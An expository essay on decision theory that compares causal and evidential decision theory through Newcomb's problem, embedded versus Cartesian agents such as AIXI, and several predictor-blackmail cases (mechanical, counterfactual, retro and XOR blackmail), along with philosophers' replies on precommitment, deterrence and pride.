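# Blackmail and acausal trade as problems for decision theories that place the agent outside the world

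## How standard theories place the agent outside the world

Decision theory studies how an agent, which can be a person, a firm or a computer program, ought to choose among options when she is unsure of their outcomes. The usual method has her imagine taking each option, estimate how well things would go, and pick the best. Philosophers mostly agree on this method, but they disagree about what she should hold fixed when she imagines choosing differently. If somebody has already forecast her choice, or a copy of her is making the same choice in another room, she has to decide whether to imagine the forecast or the copy's choice changing too. The same problem arises with threats from a good judge of character and with bargains between parties who can never communicate. Critics of the two leading theories think both go wrong in such cases because, at some point in the calculation, both treat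 the decision as something that enters the world from outside.

### Expected utility and the two standard theories

Both theories rank options by expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and an option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She values passing after a dull week of study at 1 and failing after it at −8. If she has fun instead, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. If she is 90% confident of passing with study and 20% confident without it, then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. It would be a mistake for her to decide against studying because fun makes both passing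 and failing better, since that ignores how studying changes her chances.

The calculation relies on "the probability that she passes if she studies", which can be read in two ways. The simpler reading is an ordinary conditional probability, the probability that she studies and passes divided by the probability that she studies. But conditional probabilities reflect evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the second, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second. On the other reading, the probability should reflect only what the act would cause.

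According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. According to causal decision theory (CDT), it should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defends a rival to both theories and presents the two in matching notation, where V is the utility of the outcome, E is the expected value, and OBS = x is what the agent has observed before choosing.

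EDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x)

CDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

The formulas differ only in the symbol "do", an operator due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It works on a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use a graph with three items: a hidden state of the world s, the agent's act a, and the result e that she then experiences. The hidden state influences both the act and the result, and the act influences the result. The probability of any combination is a product with one factor per item:

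P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a)

The middle factor describes how the hidden state leads to the act. To apply do(a), one deletes that factor and writes the chosen act into the last one. On the diagram, this cuts every arrow that points into the act and leaves every arrow that points out of it. The agent then imagines an act with all its usual effects and none of its usual causes. For the probability of a result, summing over the possible hidden states, the two theories give:

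EDT: P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a)

CDT: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s)

Evidential and causal decision theory differ only in the probability an agent assigns to the hidden state when she considers an act. An evidential agent updates that probability on the act, while a causal agent does not.

Causal decision theory is older than this notation. In a 1972 letter, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed weighting outcomes by the probability of a conditional, "if the agent were to do A, then S would obtain", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a developed version in 1978. Brian Skyrms's version does not use such conditionals. His agent lists the possible states of the part of the world she cannot influence, calculates the act's expected utility in each, and averages the results, weighted by how likely she currently thinks each state is. David Lewis's version has much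 the same structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold, so little in what follows depends on using Pearl's.

The standard reason for cutting those arrows is that an act can be correlated with an outcome it does not influence. In the 1950s tobacco companies suggested that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an agent who believes this. She gains 1 unit of utility from smoking and loses 10 from cancer, and she puts the probability of cancer at 80% if she smokes and 20% if she does not. The evidential expected utility of smoking is −7 and of abstaining −2, so under EDT she gives up a pleasure she believes is harmless. CDT uses the same probability of cancer for both acts, so smoking comes out ahead by exactly 1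 and she smokes.

Defenders of EDT reply with what philosophers call the tickle defence. Such a gene would presumably work by producing a desire to smoke. An agent who notices that desire already has evidence that she carries the gene, and her act adds nothing to it. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger studies models of deliberation in which agents examine their own beliefs and desires in this way, and argues that on a proper account of deliberation they can break the correlation. If he is right, EDT and CDT would agree more often than the textbook cases suggest. Another attraction of EDT is that it needs no account of what causation is.

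### Newcomb's problem

In 1960 the physicist William Newcomb devised the case that divides the theories most sharply, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B, which philosophers call one-boxing, or take both, which they call two-boxing. A predictor, meaning anyone or anything that acts on a reliable forecast of the agent's decision, has already forecast her choice and gone away. The predictor put the million in box B if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Such forecasts have been right 99% of the time, and the agent knows all of this.

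| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An evidential agent treats her own choice as a clue to the contents. If she takes one box, the predictor probably foresaw it and the box is 99% likely to be full. If she takes both, it is 99% likely to be empty. Letting dollars stand for utility:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

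Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box.

A causal agent starts from a graph in which her predisposition, the state of mind that the predictor studied, leads both to the forecast and to her act. The do-operator cuts the arrow from predisposition to act. With that arrow gone, nothing connects the act she is imagining to the contents of the box, and the probability that the box is full is some fixed number p whichever act she imagines:

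One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing for every value of p. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better in each column of the table. She therefore takes both boxes and, because the predictor usually foresees this, typically leaves with $1,000.

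With these prizes, EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. Because this threshold is so low, Everitt and colleagues argue that problems with the same structure are fairly common, since spouses, employers and parents all guess at other people's choices, seldom perfectly but often much better than chance. Such problems require that P(s | a) differ from P(s) for some state s that the act a does not influence.

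Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. In a 2020 survey, the shares were 39.0% and 31.2%. The case for one-boxing is that the only aim in the problem is money, and people who take one box almost always get a million, while people who take both almost always get a thousand.

Two-boxers have a good answer to the objection that one-boxers end up richer. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* asks the reader to imagine a friend who has seen inside box B and will signal which choice would leave the agent richer. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent already knows what the best-informed adviser would recommend and can follow the advice without waiting for it. On this view, one-boxers are richer because they were offered a full box, just as people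 who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy but didn't get rich by upgrading.

Causal theorists can also accept, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, that a rational person who expected to face Newcomb's problem would cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the disposition would cause the predictor to fill that box. On this view, cultivating the disposition is rational, but the act it later produces is still irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares find this position unstable. They accept that one can invent problems that reward any foolish rule, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. But they point out that Newcomb's predictor pays for a predicted act, regardless of how the agent arrives at it.

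The two sides disagree about whether to hold the contents of the box fixed while varying the act. The friend's advice looks decisive to those who hold the contents fixed, and the record of winnings looks decisive to those who let them vary with the act, so either argument seems unlikely to persuade the other side.

### Three senses of "outside the world"

The complaint that standard theories place the agent outside the world covers three separate assumptions, about the causes of the act, the information the environment has about the agent, and the status of the agent's observations. A theory can make one without the others, and CDT and EDT do not make the same ones.

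CDT treats the act as uncaused. The do-operator does this in a causal graph, and *Causal decision theories*, a page on the Alignment Forum, describes the same idea without graphs. The agent imagines the universe exactly as it will be at the moment of acting, changes only the physical act, and runs the laws of physics forward. No earlier event changes to account for the new act. Yudkowsky and Soares show why this is odd using a predictor who never errs. If a causal agent leaving with her $1,000 is asked what would have happened had she taken only box B, she will answer that she would have left with nothing. But that would require the perfect predictor to have made a mistake in exactly the case where she imagines choosing differently.

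The agent in this story need not believe anything false about herself. Her graph includes her own predisposition, and she can be nearly certain that she will take both boxes, that the predictor foresaw this, and that box B is empty. She can also agree that one-boxers nearly always find a full box. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that causal theorists can give their agents detailed, accurate beliefs about their own dispositions. Their objection to CDT is that the agent compares her options using faulty hypothetical scenarios, not that she must believe in uncaused choices.

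Many causal theorists would agree that their theory places the agent outside the world, but deny that this is a fault. As Everitt and colleagues put their case, an act under my direct control should not change my opinion about things the act does not affect. On this view, to deliberate is to compare acts against a background that one takes as given. In the abstract of a manuscript on PhilPapers, the philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that CDT leads agents into guaranteed losses over a series of choices. He traces these losses to the same feature, the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are contemplating.

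EDT treats the agent's act as a fact about the world, with causes like any other, and lets her draw whatever conclusions it supports. But calculating a conditional probability means dividing by the probability of the condition, so an agent who is certain that she will take both boxes cannot evaluate taking one, because she would have to divide by zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every act some positive probability. The evidential agent can therefore reason about herself as part of the world only if she is not certain what she will do.

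An agent can also stand outside the world in the sense that her environment has no information about her except her actions. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption dualism. It is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, since the board contains no forecast of the program's next move, and they think this is why the assumption is so widespread in artificial intelligence. Theorists model a dualistic, or Cartesian, agent as separate from her environment and connected to it only through actions and observations. An embedded agent is part of the world she reasons about, so other parts of that world can contain information about her. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, sees only the screen and presses only the buttons, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to improve. That world is bigger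 than she is and may contain other copies of her, and if two copies run the same code, it is unclear whether each should regard herself as controlling one body or two.

The ordinary decision table already treats the agent somewhat like Alexei. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) generalises the table into a mathematical object consisting of a set of acts, a set of states of the environment, and a function that assigns an outcome to every pairing of an act with a state. It uses Newcomb's problem as an example and treats the agent as able to choose freely among her acts. The function must supply an outcome for every pairing, including the one in which she takes only box B and finds it empty, and the one in which she takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If the predictor is perfect, neither of these ever occurs. The table itself does not record that the column depends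 on a forecast of the row, so the probabilities must include that information or it is lost.

Dualism in this sense describes CDT poorly, though critics often conflate the two. When the environment contains no information about the agent, each result has a single obvious probability given each act, so nobody needs to choose between CDT and EDT. The two theories differ once the hidden state contains information about the agent, and Everitt and colleagues present both as attempts to decide in that harder situation. A causal agent may know that the hidden state contains a complete forecast of her, but she does not treat the act she is imagining as evidence about what the forecast was.

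The standard example of pure dualism is AIXI, an idealised learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed as a theoretical standard for general intelligence. AIXI sends actions to an unknown environment and receives observations and rewards in return. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler programs more weight (the universal prior), drops the programs that conflict with its observations, and takes the action that leads to the most reward on average across the rest. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist and compare it, as others have, to a person playing a video game. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its way of choosing. It also considers only environments that a program can generate, and no program can carry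 out AIXI's own calculation. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, AIXI therefore cannot consider a world that contains a second AIXI.

AIXI also gives its own observations a special status. Each of its hypotheses predicts what it will observe next, given its actions, and AIXI tests them all against its observations so far. The hypotheses take its actions as inputs and do not predict them. Wyeth and Hutter examine a variant that removes this last asymmetry by requiring each hypothesis to predict both actions and observations. When the agent considers an action, the hypotheses that made that action likely gain weight, and the variant reasons like EDT.

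CDT and EDT also privilege the agent's observations, though in a milder way. Both formulas contain the term OBS = x, so an agent who has observed x evaluates her options only across scenarios in which she observed it, even if what she saw depended on someone's forecast of how she would respond. EDT does this even though it treats the act as one of the world's events.

An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how much this can cost. Before the agent chooses, the predictor threatens to reveal what is in box B unless she pays a fee. Suppose the fee is $100,000 and the other figures are as above. If she sees inside, she will take both boxes whatever she finds, because $1,001,000 beats $1,000,000 and $1,000 beats nothing. An evidential agent knows this about herself, and knows that if she is going to take both boxes, the predictor has probably foreseen it. Assuming the predictor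 is as reliable here as in the original problem, she expects $11,000 if the box is opened and $990,000 − $100,000 = $890,000 if she pays to keep it shut. She therefore pays to avoid learning something true and relevant. A causal agent takes both boxes either way, so she would pay nothing to keep the box shut. This counts in CDT's favour, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2024 result by Nielsen that CDT alone respects the value of information.

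### Blackmail and acausal trade

Paying someone not to open a box is close to giving in to a threat. In the sense relevant to these theories, blackmail is a threat that takes effort or resources to make, and that someone makes because she expects the target to give in. This includes more than threats to publish a secret. The expectation is essential because such a threat is worth making only against a target who is likely to give in. Acausal trade is mutual benefit between agents who cannot affect each other, each acting on a model of what the other will do. The simplest candidate is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who sit in separate rooms and each do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

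In both blackmail and acausal trade, another party acts on a model of the agent's decision. A blackmailer who foresees a refusal has reason not to make the threat, and a distant partner who foresees getting nothing back has reason to give nothing. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* calls such problems "Newcomblike", meaning that the world contains agents who resemble the decision-maker or predict her reasoning fairly accurately. Newcomb's agent chooses without knowing the prediction, but the target of blackmail has usually received the threat by the time she decides, and under both CDT and EDT she takes its arrival as given.

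## Blackmail by someone who can predict the answer

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target, and has written a program that will publish it online, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once started, the program stops only if the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours; she cannot stop it herself. She wants the money but not the exposure, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay on receiving her letter, and her predictions are perfect. The question is whether the target should pay once the letter arrives.

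An earlier version, from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), has higher stakes and a less lopsided bargain. A wealthy artificial agent trades on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code and can work out from it what the agent will do. The researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the agent can keep it dormant by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay. Soares and Fallenstein call this counterfactual blackmail.

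In ordinary blackmail, the victim can doubt whether the blackmailer would carry out the threat. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, treats this doubt as the blackmailer's main problem. In his model, the victim chooses whether to comply or resist, and the blackmailer chooses whether to accept resistance or punish it. Punishing usually leaves the blackmailer worse off, so the threat is hard to believe. Ellsberg lists four ways to make it believable: the blackmailer can bind herself irrevocably, put up forfeits, leave the victim unsure of what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. The program and the virus both use the first method. Because they leave the blackmailer no later choice about whether to punish, the outcome depends on what the victim will do and how well the blackmailer can predict it.

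### Why both theories pay

Under causal decision theory, the target pays. The program is already running, and nothing she does now can change that. She would lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing.

An evidential agent pays too, although she would have taken only one box in Newcomb's problem. Her choice in that problem was evidence about a box she could not see into, but now she already knows from the letter what the blackmailer predicted, so the program is running in every scenario she compares. If the blackmailer never errs, the probability that she gets a letter and refuses is zero, and she cannot calculate the value of refusing. If she allows even a tiny chance of error, she gets the same figures as the causal agent.

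The blackmailer can follow this reasoning too, so she can safely start the program against anyone she knows uses either theory, and she collects $1,000 each time. She leaves alone anyone who would refuse, and that person loses nothing. Similarly, Soares and Fallenstein's researcher can take $100 million from a causal agent but has no reason to release the virus against an agent that would refuse.

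Causal theorists have long known about cases like this and mostly do not count them as refutations. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls it standard lore that an agent can sometimes be better off irrational. In his example, Stormy considers blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion. She knows he would rather pay hush money than expose her and ruin himself, so she has reason to blackmail him. If she knew he was irrational enough to expose her anyway, she would leave him alone. On this view, Donald's rationality costs him money, but he should still pay once Stormy has made her demand. Yudkowsky and Soares think he should refuse even then.

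### How accurate the blackmailer must be

Whatever one thinks about refusing with the letter in hand, it is possible to compare payers and refusers before anyone has made a threat. Suppose the blackmailer always recognises a payer but sometimes mistakes a refuser for one. Let e be the probability that she wrongly threatens a given refuser. Then:

Expected loss of a payer: $1,000

Expected loss of a refuser: e × $1,000,000

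Refusing is cheaper when e is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares work through an error rate of 0.09%, at which a refuser expects to lose $900. They also give 0.011% as an error rate at which paying is better. This must be a slip, because 0.011% of $1,000,000 is only $110. A rate of 0.11% would fit their argument.

| Chance of wrongly threatening a refuser | Refuser's expected loss | Payer's expected loss |
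|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 |
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 |

The threshold is the demand divided by the damage, so it varies widely. In counterfactual blackmail it is $100 million divided by $150 million, or two thirds, so refusers come out ahead as long as the researcher wrongly attacks fewer than two thirds of them. Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a reliable blackmailer $1, and he finds it obvious that she should pay. If ruin would cost her $1,000,000, a policy of refusing costs her less only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. A commenter on Schwarz's post suggested that his example draws on this intuition about ratios. Schwarz replied that one can always suppose a blackmailer reliable enough to make refusing the better policy again, and he would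 still pay.

The threshold also falls if the blackmailer fails to threaten some payers. If she threatens only half of them, a payer's expected loss is $500, and refusing is cheaper only when e is below 0.05%.

The blackmailer in the mechanical case has reason to be careful, although an accuracy of 99.9% sounds implausible for a human judge of character. She gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1,000,000 if the target refuses. If she cares only about her average winnings, she should start the program only when she is more than about 99.9% sure of payment. By the same calculation, the researcher with the virus, who could gain $100 million or lose $150 million, would need to be only 60% sure, but the researcher's dislike of risk raises that threshold. A blackmailer who loses nothing by carrying out a threat has no such reason to be careful. If she threatens everyone regardless of how they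 will answer, e is 1, and refusers lose $1,000,000.

### Committing before the prediction

The obvious repair is precommitment, or binding oneself in advance to an act one would not choose at the time. Suppose the target learns that a blackmailer will begin studying her next week, and her bank offers to permanently block all payments to blackmailers. If she accepts, the blackmailer will discover the block and leave her alone. The block is a cause of the prediction, so a causal agent counts this benefit in full. Against a perfect predictor, she would pay up to $1,000 for the block. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers, the block still saves her $100 on average. An evidential agent would also buy the block.

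A rational agent may give something up to have fewer options, which can seem odd. But Thomas Schelling and others pointed out, as Kavka (1978) reports in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, that someone trying to deter an opponent may gain by being irrational, having fewer options or lacking relevant information. Committing is seldom easy, however. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that people who want to commit must restrict their own choices or stake their livelihoods, and that there would be no problem to solve if commitment were easy.

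A cheaper method would be for the target to resolve to refuse. This resolution is a kind of threat, because she hopes to deter the blackmailer by being ready to do something that would hurt them both. If deterrence fails, refusing will cost her $999,000 more than paying. Philosophers who wrote about nuclear weapons studied this problem in detail, with retaliation in place of refusal.

Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. It cannot bluff, because its rival would probably learn the truth through leaks or espionage. Yet if the attack came, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons against it. Kavka argues that it would be right for the nation's leaders to form the intention but that a rational and morally good agent cannot do so, and he calls such an agent "a captive in the prison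 of his own virtue". A rational intention has to rest on the agent's view of the reasons for the act, and this agent sees conclusive reasons against retaliating. She can pledge to retaliate, but then she is only trying to form the intention.

Kavka's reasons against retaliating are moral, but a similar difficulty arises when the reasons are purely selfish. A causal agent may pledge to refuse, but both she and a competent predictor know that she will see overwhelming reason to pay when the letter comes. Her pledge will not deter anyone unless she has a device like the bank's block or she herself changes in some way.

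The philosopher David Gauthier at first rejected this conclusion. In 1984 he argued that if it is rational to adopt a deterrent intention, it is also rational to act on it. He largely withdrew the claim in *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994), where his new test was whether carrying out a commitment leaves the agent better off than if she had never made it. A farmer who gets help with his harvest by sincerely promising help in return passes the test when he keeps his promise, since he would otherwise have harvested alone. Gauthier contrasts him with a farmer whose neighbour plans to stop helping repair their shared lane. The farmer threatens to let the lane decay if he does. If the neighbour stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the farmer with no usable lane, which is worse for him than repairing it alone. So he cannot rationally carry out the threat, and if he knows this he cannot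 sincerely make it.

Resolving to refuse a blackmailer also fails this test. If the letter comes anyway, refusing costs the target $1,000,000, whereas without the resolution she would have paid $1,000. But Gauthier makes an exception for standing rules. A firm may retaliate against every competitor that cuts prices, even where retaliation loses money, as long as it still does better than it would have without the rule. Suppose that 2,000 blackmailers study the target over her lifetime and one of them misjudges her. Refusing costs her $1,000,000, but a lifetime of paying would have cost $2,000,000, so her refusal passes. This exception helps only people whom many blackmailers would otherwise threaten, and the original case has only one blackmailer and one letter.

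The causal theorist David Lewis thought Gauthier was wrong to tie the two questions together. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), Lewis argues that it can be rational to form an intention to retaliate and irrational to fulfil it. He sees no contradiction, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts. By the same reasoning, a blackmailer's target should commit herself to refusing if she can, and should pay if she has not. Yudkowsky and Soares report that two other philosophers, Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept the same shift in CDT's advice over time. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a correct theory of rational choice would endorse its own use, whereas a causal agent who expects to face predictors has reason to stop following CDT.

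Lewis's answer seems to me consistent, but it leaves the agent dependent on getting the chance to bind herself in time.

 What counts as "in time" turns out to be stricter than it looks.

### When the blackmailer knows an older version of the agent

Soares and Fallenstein ask what a causal agent would turn itself into if it could rewrite its own decision procedure at will. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent will play against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. Before the copying, the agent has good causal reason to rewrite itself so that it will cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance and gets another after the copying, it declines, even though its preferences have not changed, because the copy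 is now a separate system that the agent's rewrite would not affect.

In general, a causal agent that can rewrite itself at a time t will become one that always takes the act that would have looked best in a causal calculation made at t. If a person rewrites herself in this way on Monday, she will refuse to pay a blackmailer who starts to study her on Tuesday, because on Monday her disposition to refuse could still affect what he would find. She will pay a blackmailer who works from a detailed brain scan made on Sunday, even if he doesn't make his prediction until Wednesday, because nothing she did on Monday could alter the scan. The new agent takes account of its connection to a prediction only if the prediction is based on what the agent is like from t onwards.

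Soares and Fallenstein exploit this gap in a case they call retro blackmail. The virus and the sums are the same as before, but the researcher now has the agent's original source code. After the researcher gets the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the agent can install a patch that would make it refuse all such demands. The researcher knows this and uses the original code to work out whether the agent will install the patch.

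The agent would clearly do well to be the kind that installs the patch, since the researcher would foresee this and keep the virus back. But a causal agent treats the version of itself that the researcher is modelling as a separate system, whose choice it cannot affect. It therefore compares its options as follows:

| | Modelled version installs the patch, so no virus | Modelled version declines the patch, so virus released |
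|---|---|---|
| Agent installs the patch | loses nothing | loses $150 million |
| Agent declines the patch | loses nothing | loses $100 million |

Declining the patch is never worse than accepting it and sometimes $50 million better. The same reasoning supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but here it is applied to a choice about what kind of agent to be. If the agent thinks the modelled version will decline with probability q, it expects the patch to cost q × $50 million. It may well be certain that the modelled version will decline, since it can see that it is about to decline itself. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would then pay $49 million to prevent anyone from installing the patch. If it did so and then paid the researcher $100 million, it would lose $149 million in all, whereas an agent that accepted the patch would lose nothing.

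Once her original code exists, a causal agent has no reason to install the patch, even before the theft, as long as future blackmailers will work from that code. An evidential agent would probably accept the patch, because she would treat her acceptance as evidence that the modelled version accepts too. Soares and Fallenstein hold that EDT also becomes unstable when agents can modify themselves, but this trap depends on ignoring the evidence that one's choice provides.

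The trap also requires that the researcher never look at the agent again. If the researcher checked the agent's current code before releasing the virus, installing the patch would have an ordinary causal effect, and a causal agent would install it. A committed two-boxer can accept the rest of the story, since someone who thinks it rational to take both boxes should also think it rational to decline the patch. But retro blackmail undermines the common reassurance that a causal agent that can rewrite itself would fix whatever is wrong with its theory.

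### Pride and the taste for revenge

Another way to deter a blackmailer is to want different things. Lewis saw this as a difficulty for his own position. He noted that to implant an intention to retaliate in herself, a person has to implant a desire that would motivate her to do it, and retaliating would then be a rational way to satisfy that desire. Lewis replied that if the new desire did not fit with her others, retaliation would be rational only in a minimal sense, since it would not serve her desires taken as a whole.

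In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) accepted the conclusion that Lewis resisted. He held that deterrence cases show it can be rational to change one's preferences, and that retaliating is rational once they have changed. In a later paper, he argued that whenever forming an intention to retaliate would advance an agent's aim, she should first revise the aim so that carrying out the intention would serve it. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* describes an obstacle to this, which is that a rational agent may be unable to want senseless and destructive revenge. That objection works only if rationality involves more than pursuing whatever ends one happens to have.

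Schwarz defends CDT by changing the agent's preferences. If Donald is so proud that he would rather see them both ruined than give in, refusing has the best consequences by his own standards. Stormy can see this and leaves him alone. In mechanical blackmail, the target's pride would have to make submission feel worse than losing another $999,000. In counterfactual blackmail, it would have to outweigh $50 million. Schwarz says if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal agent that cares what happens to others. For a fuller account, he recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions*.

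Schwarz raises the idea in answer to the question of why evolution would not have favoured supposedly irrational choices. *Equilibrium Vengeance* (Friedman and Singh 2006) suggests that evolution can sustain a taste for revenge but need not. It models a simple social dilemma in which players sometimes make mistakes and sometimes misread one another. The model has two long-run outcomes. In one, vengeful and non-vengeful types both survive and share the gains from cooperation. In the other, only the non-vengeful survive and there are no mutual gains.

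Pride protects the target from both mechanical and counterfactual blackmail, provided she already has it when the blackmailer studies her. It even protects her from retro blackmail if it was part of her original code. It needs no binding device, because a proud agent who receives the letter by mistake still prefers to refuse. But a causal agent without pride will not acquire it in time to stop a blackmailer who is using an older version of its code. Acquiring pride would be another patch, and the agent would decline it for the same reason as before.

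Pride also doesn't adjust to the blackmailer's error rate, which determines whether refusing or paying loses less money on average. A target who hates submission enough to refuse at an error rate of 0.09% will refuse at 0.11% as well, where refusers lose more on average than payers. She may not mind, since she no longer cares only about money.

A commenter raised a more basic objection to Schwarz in 2022, that changing the agent's utility function blurs the distinction between goals and strategies. If defenders of a theory can answer any bad result by giving the agent different desires, it is hard to see how a case could ever count against the theory. Schwarz replied that somebody still has to decide what counts as success, and that he thinks an agent without pride should pay. He concedes that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over their lifetimes by following Yudkowsky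 and Soares's theory, but he denies that this makes the theory's advice correct.

Schwarz's proud agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because pride gives it no reason to leave $1,000 behind. He thinks this hardly matters, since such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours. Soares and Fallenstein expect artificial agents to face them more readily. Their example is a system whose programmers know its inner workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

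## The letter that exploits evidential reasoning

Causal and evidential agents both pay in mechanical and counterfactual blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein also describe a letter that gets money only from evidential agents. An artificial agent that trades on the stock market hears rumours about the chief executive of a company it has invested in. It puts a 0.4% chance on a scandal that would force the executive to resign and cost the agent $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for honesty has the agent's source code and can predict its replies perfectly. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, and sends a letter asking for $100 million if exactly one of these statements is true:

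- There is no scandal, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter.
- There is a scandal, and the agent will refuse on receiving the letter.

The sender explains this procedure in the letter but does not reveal which statement is true. Soares and Fallenstein called the case evidential blackmail, but most later writers call it XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which requires exactly one of two statements to be true. Yudkowsky and Soares retell it with a homeowner who has heard a rumour of termites. An infestation would cost her $1,000,000, and the sender asks for $1,000.

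Yudkowsky has objected to the newer name because the case isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The sender did not bring the termites and will do nothing to a homeowner who refuses, so the letter contains no threat. It even gives a refuser who receives it a free warning, since she can infer that she has termites and call an exterminator.

### Why only the evidential agent pays

Once the letter has arrived, an evidential agent considers what each reply would indicate. Paying would indicate that there is no scandal and that the agent loses only the $100 million, while refusing would indicate a scandal and a loss of $150 million. The agent pays because that is the better news.

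Unlike the letter in mechanical blackmail, this one reveals only how the prediction and the scandal are linked, not the prediction itself, so the agent's reply is evidence about the scandal.

A causal agent reasons that there either is a scandal or there isn't, and that its reply cannot change which. If it thinks, having read the letter, that a scandal has probability t, its expected losses are:

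Paying: $100 million + t × $150 million

Refusing: t × $150 million

Refusing is $100 million cheaper than paying, whatever t is. The causal agent knows it will refuse, so it can infer from the letter that there is a scandal. This is bad news, but paying would not make the scandal go away.

### What a policy of paying costs

Payers and refusers receive the letter in opposite circumstances:

| | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) |
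|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | no letter, loses $150 million | letter, loses $100 million |
| Agent that would refuse | letter, loses $150 million | no letter, loses nothing |

Both have the same chance of a scandal. Before anyone sends a letter, their expected losses are:

Payer: 0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $100 million = $100.2 million

Refuser: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

If the disaster has probability p, a payer's expected loss exceeds a refuser's by (1 − p) times the demand. The cost of the disaster doesn't affect this difference because both suffer it equally often. An evidential agent that chose its policy before any letter came would therefore decide to refuse, which is how updateless versions of EDT avoid paying.

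An evidentialist could answer that this compares the wrong groups. Among agents who receive the letter, those who pay always lose $100 million and those who refuse always lose $150 million. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an anonymous correspondent made a similar argument to Soares: the best plan beforehand is never to pay, but the best response to the letter is to pay. Soares denied the second part. A homeowner's reply has no effect on whether she has termites, so paying only wastes $1,000. Her way of responding determines only whether she gets letters when she has termites or when she doesn't.

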